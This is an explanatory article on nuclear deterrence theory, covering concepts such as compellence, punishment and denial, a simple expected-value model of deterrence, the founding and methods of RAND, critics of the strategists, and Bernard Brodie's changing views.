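# Nuclear deterrence theory, mutual assured destruction and the RAND strategists

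## What deterrence means and what the strategists disagreed about

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Deterrence theory is about when such a threat works, what weapons it needs and what makes an enemy believe it. Most of the theory was developed in the United States between 1945 and the mid-1960s. Much of it came from people who worked at or with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, whose main client in those years was the US Air Force. The most important here are the political scientist Bernard Brodie, the mathematical logician Albert Wohlstetter, the economist Thomas Schelling and the physicist Herman Kahn. The phrase "mutual assured destruction" (MAD) draws on their arguments and describes the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

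The idea of deterrence is far older than the bomb. In Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, quoted in Long's *Deterrence* (2008), Hermocrates of Syracuse argues that men who fear one another think twice before attacking. But the RAND analyst Alan Vick observed in 1983 that hardly anyone outside criminal law studied deterrence closely between that war and 1945.

### Deterrence, defence and compellence

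To deter is to prevent an action by making the other side expect to lose more from it than it would gain. Glenn Snyder, a political scientist who wrote on the subject from 1959, distinguished deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's ability to do harm. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, stresses that deterrence is therefore psychological and defence mainly physical. A missile submarine, for example, cannot protect its owner's country once an attack comes, so its whole value to the owner lies in deterring one.

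A threat can also aim to make an opponent do something, or undo something it has already done. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for such threats in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. President Kennedy's demand in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, backed by a naval blockade, fits the definition.

Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because, as Schelling explained, the state making the threat has to act first. A state that wants to deter lays its minefield or announces its line and then waits, indefinitely if the threat works. A state that wants to compel has to start something and keep it up until the opponent gives way. It needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can keep putting off compliance. It also has to make clear how much it wants, since a demand to "go back" raises the question of how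 far. And it has to be able to bear its own pressure until the opponent yields. A bomb that would kill both parties can deter an opponent from crossing a line, since nobody expects to set it off, but it is a poor tool for forcing back an opponent who has already crossed.

Long adds a psychological reason. In experiments, people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they face a loss, which favours whoever is upholding the status quo. This advantage depends on both parties agreeing on what the status quo is, and they may not.

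### Punishment and denial

Snyder also distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards, whether or not the attack succeeds. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack will fail. Schelling gives an everyday example of the contrast in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he writes that societies mostly deal with criminals by hurting them later, or threatening to, and only sometimes by keeping them out with walls and armed guards.

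Yamashita tabulates the trade-off from Snyder's 1959 paper. Under punishment, the attacker might suffer heavy damage, but the defender is generally unlikely to inflict it, and the attacker finds the damage hard to estimate. Under denial, the potential damage is lower, but the defender is much more likely to respond, and the attacker can estimate the damage more easily. According to Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), most of the classic studies judge denial more reliable, because an attacker can doubt a defender's willingness to punish but cannot easily doubt an army standing in the way. That army can also inflict considerable damage, and Snyder warned that nobody can draw an absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment.

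Nuclear weapons made denial difficult. A defence that stops nine bombers in ten works well against ordinary bombs, but it is close to useless when each bomber that gets through can destroy a city. Intercontinental missiles were even harder to stop. Long concludes that denial became unpromising for most of the Cold War. The theory is therefore largely about threats of punishment, which an enemy has more reason to doubt than threats of denial.

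### Whom the threat protects, and when it operates

Direct deterrence protects a state's own territory, while extended deterrence protects an ally. Extended deterrence was the harder problem for the United States throughout the Cold War, because it meant persuading Soviet leaders that an American president would risk New York to defend Paris. Even the strongest American promise, Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, left room for doubt, because it commits each member to "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Mazarr describes this wording as a compromise between European governments, which wanted something close to an automatic response, and a US Congress that wanted to keep its war powers. Stationing American troops in Europe was one way to reduce the doubt, since an invader would have had to fight them at once.

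Patrick Morgan, another political scientist, distinguished immediate from general deterrence. Immediate deterrence occurs in a crisis, such as the Cuban missile crisis, when one side is seriously considering an attack and the other threatens retaliation to stop it. General deterrence is far more common. In *General deterrence*, Morgan (2009) defines it by three features: at least one opponent would consider attacking if a suitable occasion arose, the other keeps forces and gives warnings, and because of them the would-be attacker never gets beyond preliminary thoughts. As Quackenbush (2010) points out in *Deterrence theory*, immediate deterrence is needed only when general deterrence has already failed. A researcher who studies only crises is therefore studying failures of general deterrence, and its successes are hard to count because they leave little evidence.

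These are Western definitions, and not all other governments share them. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, cites the Russian defence ministry's military encyclopaedia, in which "strategic deterrence" includes measures with and without the use of force. In Russian doctrine, deterrence continues in wartime as well as in peacetime. American and Russian officers may therefore mean quite different things by "deterrence".

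### Targets and the order of attack

Counterforce targeting means aiming at the enemy's weapons, and countervalue targeting means aiming at its cities and industry. The strategists used "first strike" to mean a nuclear attack intended to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. A country has second-strike capability if it has forces that can survive such an attack and retaliate.

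The pairs overlap, because a first strike has to be mainly counterforce. An attacker that spends its weapons on cities leaves the victim's bombers and missiles able to retaliate. A retaliating state has less reason to aim at weapons, since some of the enemy's silos and airfields will already be empty. Accurate missiles can therefore alarm an opponent even when their owner calls them purely defensive, because a missile needs little accuracy to hit a city but a great deal to destroy another missile in a concrete silo.

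### The basic calculation

Suppose an attacker expects a gain $G$ from an attack and a loss $L$ if the victim retaliates, and puts the probability of retaliation at $p$. The attack is worth $G - pL$ to it. If holding back is worth zero, the threat deters when

$$pL > G, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > G/L.$$

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, any probability above 0.1 deters a calculating attacker. The attack is worth $10 - 5 = 5$ at $p = 0.05$, so the attacker goes ahead, but it is worth $10 - 20 = -10$ at $p = 0.2$, so the attacker does not.

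This version assumes that the attacker keeps its gain even if the victim retaliates. Alexander George, a political scientist who studied deterrence through historical cases, used a formula in which retaliation also wipes out the gain, and Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, works his examples the same way. The condition becomes $pL > (1-p)G$, and the threshold for the same numbers falls slightly, to 10/110 or about 0.09. The difference is trivial when the loss is much larger than the gain but large when the two are close. If both are 10, the threshold is one half when retaliation cancels the gain. If the attacker keeps the gain, even certain retaliation only leaves the attacker indifferent.

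Denial changes the same calculation by lowering the attacker's expected gain. If defences cut the chance of success to one in five, the expected gain drops from 10 to 2, and punishment then needs a probability of only 0.02 to deter the attack.

Most of the later quarrels are about what goes into $p$. If $s$ is the attacker's estimate of the chance that enough weapons will survive the attack and reach their targets, and $w$ is its estimate of the chance that the victim's leaders would then order their use, the probability of retaliation is $p = s \times w$. A force that is almost certain to survive ($s = 0.95$), held by a government that would almost certainly not use it ($w = 0.1$), gives 0.095, just short of the 0.1 needed. The result is the same with the numbers reversed, when a resolute government has a force that an attacker can nearly always destroy on the ground. Values of 0.4 for both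 give 0.16, which is enough to deter. If either estimate is below 0.1, no increase in the other can raise $p$ to the level needed.

The chain of command has to survive along with the weapons. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) lists making and communicating the decision to retaliate as a hurdle for a retaliatory force, right after surviving the attack. The loss also depends on how much of the force survives. If half the weapons are destroyed and the rest can do only half the damage, $L$ falls to 50 and the threshold doubles to 0.2.

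Whether a state has the will to retaliate is a question of credibility, the degree to which the other side believes it would carry out its threat. Quackenbush describes the problem as a two-move game. A challenger chooses whether to attack, and if it does, the defender chooses whether to fight or concede. If both sides rank nuclear war as the worst possible outcome, the challenger knows that a rational defender will concede, so it attacks and the threat is worthless. On the view Quackenbush favours, a threat is credible only if the defender would prefer fighting to conceding. When the challenger cannot see the defender's preferences, credibility is its estimate of the probability that the defender has this preference, which is the same as $w$. Quackenbush finds it hard to imagine a government absorbing a massive nuclear attack and doing nothing. That objection seems right for a massive attack,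 but it is much weaker when the attack is small or falls on another country.

Vick set out these calculations with some care, but he called the numbers truly arbitrary and did not think that leaders in Washington or Moscow used them. He also saw a danger in taking them literally. If the loss is close to infinite, the formula implies that any probability above zero deters, so a small and barely credible force would be enough. Vick cited psychological research suggesting that most people treat a very small chance of a terrible event as no chance at all, as they do when they board airliners. The research concerned individuals, not governments deciding on war, but it is a fair reason to doubt that destructiveness alone can replace a believable threat.

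The example also assumes that holding back has a value of zero. Mazarr argues that aggressors have acted from a desperate sense of need about as often as from opportunism. If leaders expect to lose 5 by doing nothing, the probability needed to deter them rises from 0.1 to 0.15. If they expect the other side to attack whatever they do, waiting may look worse than striking. Long, following Schelling, treats reassurance as part of deterrence because an opponent has no reason to comply if it expects to be punished anyway.

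### The weapons behind the arguments

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. No other country had such a weapon until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Both countries could deliver their bombs only by aircraft, which took hours to reach their targets and spent most of their time parked on airfields that an enemy could find.

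Hydrogen bombs made it possible for a single aircraft to destroy the largest city. The first full American test, on 1 November 1952, yielded the equivalent of about ten million tons of TNT, some 700 times the Hiroshima explosion. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953, and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Then missiles cut the warning time from hours to about thirty minutes. Soviet engineers flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch the Sputnik satellite that October. The first American one, Atlas, went on alert in 1959. Outsiders struggled to keep up with the technology. Wohlstetter noted that as late as 1956 the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate, had written that a hydrogen bomb small enough for such a missile seemed unlikely. The early missiles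 needed fuelling before launch and had little or no protection, which made them tempting targets.

Submarines offered a solution to this problem. The USS *George Washington* left on the first patrol with Polaris missiles in November 1960, and an enemy could not destroy it in a first strike without finding it. From 1962 the US Air Force also put solid-fuelled Minuteman missiles, which could launch within minutes, into underground silos. The Soviet Union did not have a comparable submarine force until the late 1960s.

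The strategists therefore disagreed partly because they were writing at different times about different arsenals. When Brodie published his first essays on the bomb in 1946, only the United States had atomic weapons, and it had just a handful. Wohlstetter wrote in 1958 about a bomber force that he expected to predominate into the early 1960s. Schelling and Kahn published their best-known books in 1960 and the years just after, as missiles were entering service.

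### Two questions

The strategists disagreed about what deterrence requires and what a government should do if it fails. Brodie held that the prospect of retaliation makes averting war the chief purpose of armed force, and that a war that broke out anyway would have to stay limited to serve any purpose. Wohlstetter answered that a threat to retaliate is not credible without forces that can survive a well-planned attack, and that such forces are difficult and expensive to maintain. Schelling thought deterrence depended mainly on commitment and the shared risk of disaster, and he expected bargaining to continue after the fighting started. Kahn thought deterrence might well fail and wanted the country to prepare to fight, limit the damage and recover, partly because a government that could survive a war could more easily make its threats believable.

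## How RAND's civilian analysts came to shape nuclear strategy

RAND began as an attempt to keep wartime scientists working for the Air Force. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, expected missiles to dominate future wars and worried that his scientists would go back to universities and industry. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, he had $30 million left over from his research budget, and at a lunch near San Francisco in the autumn of 1945 he pledged $10 million of it to a new group of civilian researchers. Universities were poorly suited to secret work and the civil service paid too little, so Arnold placed the group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company in Santa Monica. Arnold and the company's president, Donald Douglas, were old hunting friends, and Arnold's son had married Douglas's daughter.

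Project RAND (for "research and development") was running by March 1946. It produced its first report, on launching a satellite, that May, with a deadline of three weeks according to RAND's *Our History*. In May 1948 RAND left Douglas and became an independent non-profit corporation. Hounshell (1997) explains in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* that Douglas's managers feared that housing a privileged adviser to the Air Force would hurt their chances of selling it aircraft. The Ford Foundation lent RAND $1 million interest-free and guaranteed a bank loan, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*. The Air Force remained RAND's main client.

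Engineers dominated RAND in its early years. According to Hounshell's figures, the missile, electronics and aircraft departments received 62% of the research budget in the first half of 1949, while social science received 11% and economics 6%. Yet Brodie joined the social science department and Wohlstetter joined economics. Kahn came from physics, and Schelling worked with RAND from outside before spending a year there in the late 1950s.

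American Heritage credits the mathematician John Williams with bringing social scientists to RAND. Williams was keen on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and he wanted people who could estimate what consumers and governments value. Hounshell found no direct evidence for this story and thinks social scientists were there from the start.

### Authority on a war nobody had fought

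Military commanders had begun listening to civilian scientists in the Second World War because of operational research, the study of combat records to find better ways of using weapons. British aircraft, for example, were sinking few German submarines with depth charges set to explode at 100 feet, the depth a submarine could reach in the two minutes' warning it had on average. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues saw that pilots would probably miss a submarine that deep because they could no longer see it. The submarines that pilots could hit had had less warning and were only about 25 feet down. Once the British set the charges to explode at 25 feet, the results improved so much that captured crews suspected the British were using a new explosive.

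Blackett worked from records of real attacks, but nobody had such records for a war between two nuclear powers. The analysts used this to their advantage, because a general's experience of bombing Germany was no longer much of a qualification. In a much-repeated story, Alain Enthoven, an economist who moved from RAND to the Pentagon, told a general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had.

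Access to secret information and a willingness to calculate the effects of nuclear weapons also helped RAND's analysts gain influence. RAND's physicists learned in 1951 that a hydrogen bomb looked feasible. Four analysts, among them Brodie and the economist Charles Hitch, drew circles showing the bomb's effects and laid them over maps. They found that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people, even if the inhabitants had shelters of the Second World War type. James Lipp, who headed the missiles department, worked out that using such bombs on a European battlefield would kill nearly two million people even in the best case. He left the project after three weeks. Ernst Plesset, the physicist who had started the project, briefed the secretaries of defense and state in March 1952, and a RAND vice-president briefed President Truman later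 that month.

The generals' critics had no experience of nuclear war either. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, the historian Gregg Herken and Solly Zuckerman, a former scientific adviser to the British government, disagreed over whether to call the RAND strategists experts. Zuckerman reserved the word for scientists with practical knowledge of the weapons. Herken replied that he meant anyone who had officially advised the American government on the subject. His definition fairly describes who had access, but it leaves open whether their advice was any good.

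### How systems analysis works

Operational research improved the use of existing weapons, but RAND wanted to advise on which weapons to buy for a war five or ten years away, when both the technology and the enemy's plans might have changed. Its method, systems analysis, compared whole weapon systems, including their bases, fuel, crews and defences. Analysts set an objective, listed alternative ways of achieving it, and modelled what each would cost and accomplish. They then varied what the enemy might do and looked for an option that performed well across those assumptions, even if it was not the best under any one of them.

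An invented example shows why the enemy's choices matter. Suppose a government has $1 billion and wants at least 75 bombers to reach their targets. It can buy propeller aircraft at $5 million each, jets at $10 million each, or a mix. Against light defences, 90% of the propeller aircraft and 96% of the jets get through. Against heavy defences, 30% of the propeller aircraft and 80% of the jets get through.

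| Force bought for $1 billion | Reach targets, light defences | Reach targets, heavy defences |
|---|---|---|
| 200 propeller aircraft | 180 | 60 |
| 100 jets | 96 | 80 |
| 100 propeller aircraft and 50 jets | 138 | 70 |

An analyst who assumes light defences will recommend the propeller aircraft, because the same money puts nearly twice as many of them over the target. But the enemy can see these aircraft coming into service and build heavier defences, and then only the jets meet the objective. A proper study would also vary the prices and loss rates, and the analyst might then design a fourth option.

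RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* ranks asking good questions and inventing alternatives well above working the model. It compares an analyst who has learned only the calculations to someone who hopes good handwriting will produce a good novel. In 1954, RAND analysts studying how to protect bombers from missiles considered both an inaccurate attack without warning and an accurate, very powerful one with warning. They claimed only that their measures were adequate and better than no protection for the same money, not that they were optimal.

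### The Paxson study

RAND's first large systems analysis went badly wrong. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. A team led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson looked for the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage on a fixed budget, and ran more than 400,000 combinations through hundreds of equations. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) recounts that in 1950 the team recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller aircraft, many of them decoys without bombs. Soviet defences would shoot down a great many, but enough would get through.

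The criterion, the quantity that the study maximised, gave no weight to aircrews' lives, so it was logical to send crews in cheap aircraft that were likely to be shot down. The team also assumed a single strike, so a crew that came home had no further value in the calculation. Senior Air Force officers, many of them former pilots, were furious. They also had a more self-interested reason to object, since they wanted advanced jets and the study recommended aircraft close to the bombers of the last war.

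Banzhaf notes that Paxson's team also ran versions of its analysis that minimised crew lives lost, or tons of aircraft lost, for each unit of damage. But the team had no way to weigh lives against dollars. The RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer immediately raised this problem in an internal memorandum. He wrote that replacing a trained man might cost $10,000, but the country might willingly lose $15,000 worth of machinery to save him. The planners, he argued, needed to know the most the country would give up. He admitted that this sounded cold-blooded.

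Hitch and his colleague Roland McKean thought in 1960 that no such figure would be generally valid. As Banzhaf describes their approach, the analyst should work out the cheapest force for each level of casualties and show officials the whole range. If one force costs $1 billion and loses 500 men, and another costs $1.2 billion and loses 300, it is the official who picks the second, not the analyst, who has decided that saving 200 lives is worth at least $200 million. A group of RAND economists that included Hitch had already pointed out in 1951 that any choice implies a price for lives, but they wanted the designers to learn that price early and use it.

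The model also had more ordinary faults. In its simulated air battles, fighters shot down 60% of their opponents, whereas the figure in the Second World War was nearer 2%. This was one of the few parts of the study that anyone could check against real combat. Historians still disagree about another supposed fault. Hounshell writes that the team ignored the shortage of material for bombs, while Banzhaf, following Hirshleifer, says that the team imposed a limit on it that made little sense for long-range planning.

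RAND became more modest. Edward Barlow, who led its next big study, on air defence, warned that analysts tended to leave out whatever they could not yet measure. A memorandum by RAND (1951) set out the study's main assumptions and invited the Air Force to examine them. When this study also fell short of a general theory of air warfare, RAND gave up the search for one and turned to narrower questions. It made its reputation with these narrower studies, including Wohlstetter's best-known work, on where to base bombers.

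### Into the Pentagon

John F. Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, took office in January 1961 and hired several RAND analysts. Hitch became comptroller, in charge of the budget. Enthoven worked under him and later headed a separate systems analysis office. Henry Rowen, an economist who had worked with Wohlstetter on the bomber-basing study, went to the office for international security. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* presents this as somewhat ironic, because the Air Force had created RAND and civilians were now using RAND's methods to question Air Force requests.

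Hitch's main instrument was the planning, programming and budgeting system. Until then, each service had largely drawn up its own budget a year at a time, under headings such as personnel and procurement. Officials could not easily tell from these budgets what the country was spending on nuclear retaliation, or what an aircraft approved that year would cost to operate later. Hitch grouped spending by purpose and projected it over several years. The Navy's Polaris submarines and the Air Force's Minuteman missiles and bombers now came under one heading, so McNamara's staff could compare how cheaply each would destroy a given set of targets after a Soviet attack. Planners worked out what forces the country needed and scheduled them in a five-year programme, and the annual budget covered the programme's first year. In 1965 President Johnson told the civilian departments to adopt a similar system.

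The military services resented this, partly because it moved decisions away from them. An officer who wanted a new bomber now had to justify choosing it over a submarine, in terms that Enthoven's staff knew much better than he did.

### The dispute over their influence

Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) puts a small circle of RAND theorists close to the centre of American nuclear policy. American Heritage largely agrees, saying that McNamara adopted their ideas completely, at least in his first few years. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, quotes the political scientist Richard Rosecrance's judgement that probably no civilian strategist of the nuclear age had more influence than Wohlstetter. The book's commentators are mostly Wohlstetter's former colleagues and students, which is a reason for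 some caution.

The historian Bruce Kuklick disagrees in *Blind Oracles* (2006). He argues that the intellectuals who most influenced American strategy, such as Henry Kissinger, understood how politics and power work. Other brilliant thinkers, he says, often played a minor part and at best supplied a rationale for policies that governments had adopted for political reasons. Heineman, reviewing the book, found its account of such thinkers' pretensions unsettling.

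The hydrogen bomb study gives Kuklick some support. American Heritage says that the RAND briefings helped build support for the bomb, but Truman had ordered work on it in January 1950, two years before he heard one. Few of the officials took up Brodie's conclusion that bombing Soviet cities no longer served any purpose, but many liked his suggestion that the new weapon could stop the Soviet army on the battlefield. They seem to have taken what suited them, as the Air Force had done with Paxson's study when it rejected the bomber he recommended.

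McNamara's arrival also fits Kuklick's account fairly well. McNamara had become known for statistical management in the wartime air forces, and he wanted control over the services before he met most of the RAND men. His staff's comparisons counted against the B-70, a very expensive supersonic bomber that he limited to a few prototypes, but President Eisenhower had already cut back the program in 1959 without their help.

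Other cases are harder to reconcile with Kuklick's view that RAND only supplied excuses. In February 1954 the RAND analyst Bruno Augenstein argued that hydrogen warheads would be so light and powerful that even an inaccurate intercontinental missile would be worth having. Hounshell thinks his report played an important role in the deliberations of the committee that recommended building one at once. In 1962, when the Air Force tried to rein in RAND under pressure from Congress, RAND's president threatened to close the organisation down. The Air Force gave way, which suggests that it valued RAND for more than excuses. Its negotiator complained of having "a gun at our head".

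The analysts probably had the most influence on which weapons the government bought and the terms officials used to argue about them, and less on whether the government wanted those weapons at all. Although American Heritage describes the analysts as powerful, it adds that policymakers who considered applying their theories in a real crisis always drew back.

### Green, Rapoport and the replies

Some critics thought the analysts had too much influence. The political scientist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that deterrence theory only appeared to be a neutral science. An analyst who compares bombers with missiles has already accepted the client's view that the country needs one or the other, and disarmament is never among the options compared. Green thought technical language made political preferences look like findings and discouraged ordinary citizens from arguing with them.

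Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, knew game theory well and thought the strategists misused it. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he objected that a probability is meaningful when an event has happened many times, as car accidents have, but that nobody can observe how often nuclear wars begin, so a strategist who enters 2% in a calculation is guessing. Rapoport also relied on the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two RAND mathematicians had devised in 1950. If an arms race is such a game, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built any. He concluded that strategic reasoning can lead two perfectly rational governments to a result neither wants, and that only people willing to ask what is right, as well as what is in their interest, can escape it.

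Wohlstetter replied in a 1964 essay, *Sin and Games in America*, that critics had greatly exaggerated the part game theory played in strategic studies. That seems true of his own work, which relied far more on distances, costs and bomb damage. Schelling had already written in 1960 that most conflicts mix common and opposed interests, and that a theory of pure conflict would miss what matters in them. This supports part of Rapoport's point, but Schelling thought the remedy was better strategic theory. Kahn more bluntly asked people who found such work too cold whether they would prefer a warm, human error.

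The strategists had a reasonable defence of their use of estimated probabilities. A government has to decide how many missiles to buy whether or not anyone can measure the chance of war, and a written guess is easier to challenge than an unspoken one. But this defence holds only if analysts treat their numbers as guesses. American Heritage argues that the method hardened into dogma over the years, and that its comfortable vocabulary made nuclear war look like a game of chess. Johnson, in *A Litany of Horrors*, adds that most RAND analyses were formal and mathematical and rarely drew on research into how societies functioned. He blames this for the organisation's poor advice on Vietnam.

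Green's objection is harder to answer. Hitch and McKean could say that they left the choice of values to elected governments and the officials under them, and that writing down a model's assumptions at least lets others find the bad ones. Pilots did find the value missing from Paxson's study, but they cared about bomber crews and were paying for the research. The same study counted damage to the Soviet Union purely as a benefit, and Soviet civilians had no way to object.

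## Brodie: nuclear weapons make avoiding war the main purpose of armed force

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old specialist in sea power at Yale when he read that an atomic bomb had fallen on Hiroshima. According to *Brodie and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013), he dropped naval strategy within days and started a book about the new weapon. In the two essays that open *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), he argued for deterrence before the word was in common use. He was arguing with both the Air Force officers who were telling the press that two days of ordinary bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima and the many scientists who believed that only a world government could now prevent a catastrophe.

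### The argument of 1946

Brodie began by claiming that one to ten bombs could destroy any city in the world. He agreed with the officers that some 500 bombers carrying ordinary explosives could have wrecked Hiroshima, but the same 500 aircraft with atomic bombs could wreck 500 cities like Hiroshima in the same time. He thought the main change was in speed, because an attacker could now do in days what the Allies had taken years to do to Germany.

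He then argued that no defence against atomic bombs could be good enough. Admiral Chester Nimitz had assured the public that people had eventually found a counter to every weapon in history. Brodie replied that people call a defence successful when it only reduces the damage. On 28 August 1944, the best day of London's defence against German V-1 flying bombs, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England, and four reached the city. If those four had been atomic bombs, Londoners would not have considered the defence a success.

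Distance no longer gave much protection either. A bomber normally had to carry enough fuel to return and enough bombs to justify the trip, so an aircraft that could fly 6,000 miles nonstop had an effective range of less than 1,500. An air force with atomic bombs could accept a one-way flight carrying a single bomb. In November 1945 an American B-29, stripped of its combat equipment, had flown about 8,200 miles from Guam to Washington.

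Brodie also argued that having more bombs than an enemy stops mattering beyond a certain point, because a country has only so many targets worth an atomic bomb. The 92 American cities with at least 100,000 people held about 29% of the population. Adding the next 107 cities, down to 50,000 people, raised the share only to about 34%. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either side's economy, a country with 6,000 would have little advantage over a country with 2,000. He still expected governments to keep building bombs, since none could know the critical number in advance and all would want the political credit for being ahead.

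These premises seem to favour whoever strikes first, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie thought this was true only if the aggressor had no reason to fear retaliation. Otherwise, it would gain very little by destroying the enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own. A good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack, and what the attacker expected mattered more than what would actually happen.

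Brodie therefore argued that the first task of American security was to guarantee that the country could retaliate. Until then, he wrote, the military's chief purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He added that it could have almost no other useful purpose.

He also described the forces this required. The country could not mobilise its factories after an attack, as it had after Pearl Harbor, because the factories would be gone. It would have to fight with the men and equipment it already had. A separate retaliatory force would keep its bombs underground on many scattered reservations, and its commander would be free to launch once he had established that atomic bombs were hitting the country. Brodie gave him this freedom because orders might never arrive, but it also meant that one officer's mistake could start a nuclear war. Brodie dismissed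 proposals to rebuild American cities as long, thin strips, at an estimated cost of $300 billion. A city nine miles long and one mile wide would take three bombs to destroy instead of one, but an enemy could supply the two extra bombs for far less than it would cost to rebuild the city.

### What he got right and wrong

Much of this held up well. Brodie expected other countries to be producing atomic bombs in quantity within five to ten years, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had suggested in 1945 that foreign bombs were a problem for his listeners' grandchildren. Brodie was right that uranium would prove plentiful. He also saw that a fleet carrying atomic bombs could disappear into the oceans during a crisis and make an aggressor hesitate, which is roughly what missile submarines did from 1960. Krepon (2014), in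 *Brodie at the Beginning*, concedes that some of Brodie's predictions were wrong but thinks nobody saw the nuclear future more clearly.

Brodie's worst technical mistake was to doubt that anyone would build a huge bomb. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the energy released, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful reaches only ten times as far and destroys 100 times the area. He reasoned that scarce uranium would therefore do more damage in several small bombs than in one huge one. This was sensible for fission bombs, but hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from fusing light elements that are far easier to obtain. By the cube-root rule Brodie used, the American test of November 1952, some 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could have levelled about 300 square miles, compared with the 365 square miles of New York City, for which he had allowed ten bombs.

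He was also sure that any country using atomic bombs in a war would drop hundreds or thousands in its opening attack, since even the first would expose it to reprisals. He thought a major war without atomic bombs was unlikely, because if governments feared retaliation enough not to use the bomb, that fear would probably stop them going to war at all.

No nuclear war has tested the first belief. The second looks doubtful, since the United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 without using its nuclear weapons, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969 when both countries had them. Neither case was the all-out war between great powers that Brodie had in mind, but both show governments holding back while fighting, which he had called foreign to human nature. He had also assumed that the bomb was too powerful and too scarce to use on anything smaller than a city, but within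 a decade both superpowers had warheads meant for the battlefield.

### Hydrogen bombs and the break with RAND's analysts

Brodie gave up the idea of all-out nuclear use quite early. According to Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, he advised the Air Force on targets in the early 1950s and suggested that holding Soviet cities hostage might be more useful than destroying them. A government has much less reason to stop fighting once its cities have been destroyed.

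Because of the hydrogen bomb, Brodie then came to believe that all-out war could serve no purpose. While working on RAND's hydrogen bomb study, he had learned how few such bombs it would take to destroy the largest Soviet cities. He reasoned that once the Soviet Union could do the same to the United States, no policy could be worth such a war. In 1946 he had cited Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who described war as an instrument of policy, to argue that the victor in an atomic war would still have to invade and occupy the loser. He now used Clausewitz to argue for restraint, and in a 1954 article, *Unlimited Weapons and Limited War*, he concluded that governments had to find ways of keeping wars limited.

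His book *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959) combined these ideas with much of his colleagues' work on protecting bombers and missiles. Zellen (2015), in *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb*, cites a description of it as a synthesis of the main strategic ideas since 1945. The extracts in Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie Wonkathon* (2012) show that his view had changed. In 1946 he had set aside the question of who would win the next war, but now he wrote that the outcome mattered as long as war was possible, because some outcomes would be much worse than others. He found it bizarre to start a preventive war now on the grounds that later leaders would be too stupid to handle the danger. He also warned that a country could frighten its opponent too much, especially by seeming too ready to fire. He still put deterring a war far ahead of improving the odds of winning it when the two conflicted.

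Brodie stayed at RAND until 1966, but by then he had little in common with its leading analysts. He had argued for using economics in strategy before most of them arrived, but he came to think that the economists knew too little history and politics, a criticism he made at length in *War and Politics* (1973). Comparing weapons by cost and effect cannot establish whether Soviet leaders want to attack, and Brodie thought his colleagues often assumed that they did. He also rejected Wohlstetter's view that the balance between the superpowers was delicate.

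The other part was about Europe, where RAND's former analysts in the Pentagon wanted NATO to build up its conventional forces to resist a Soviet invasion without nuclear weapons. Brodie thought the danger of nuclear war already made such an invasion very unlikely, and by 1965 he was defending the threat to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Zellen describes Kahn as a former colleague of Brodie's who became a rival, and suggests that Brodie's growing absorption in Clausewitz made his work more lasting but less widely read.

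### The nuclear revolution

Political scientists later turned Brodie's argument into a general theory of how nuclear weapons change world politics. Robert Jervis gave the fullest version in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). The theory applies only when both states have second-strike capability, so having a few bombs is not enough.

Jervis explained the reasoning in a shorter article, *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Jervis, 1988). A country can sensibly fight a war that leaves it worse off if giving in would have been worse. Britain and France lost a great deal in the Second World War, but less than they would have lost under Hitler. An all-out nuclear war fails this test because almost any concession would be better than the result. A government losing a conventional war can also usually ask for terms before its losses become unbearable, but nuclear destruction could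 come within hours and may leave no time to do so. Since a small clash could get out of control, leaders have reason to be careful long before anyone intends a nuclear attack.

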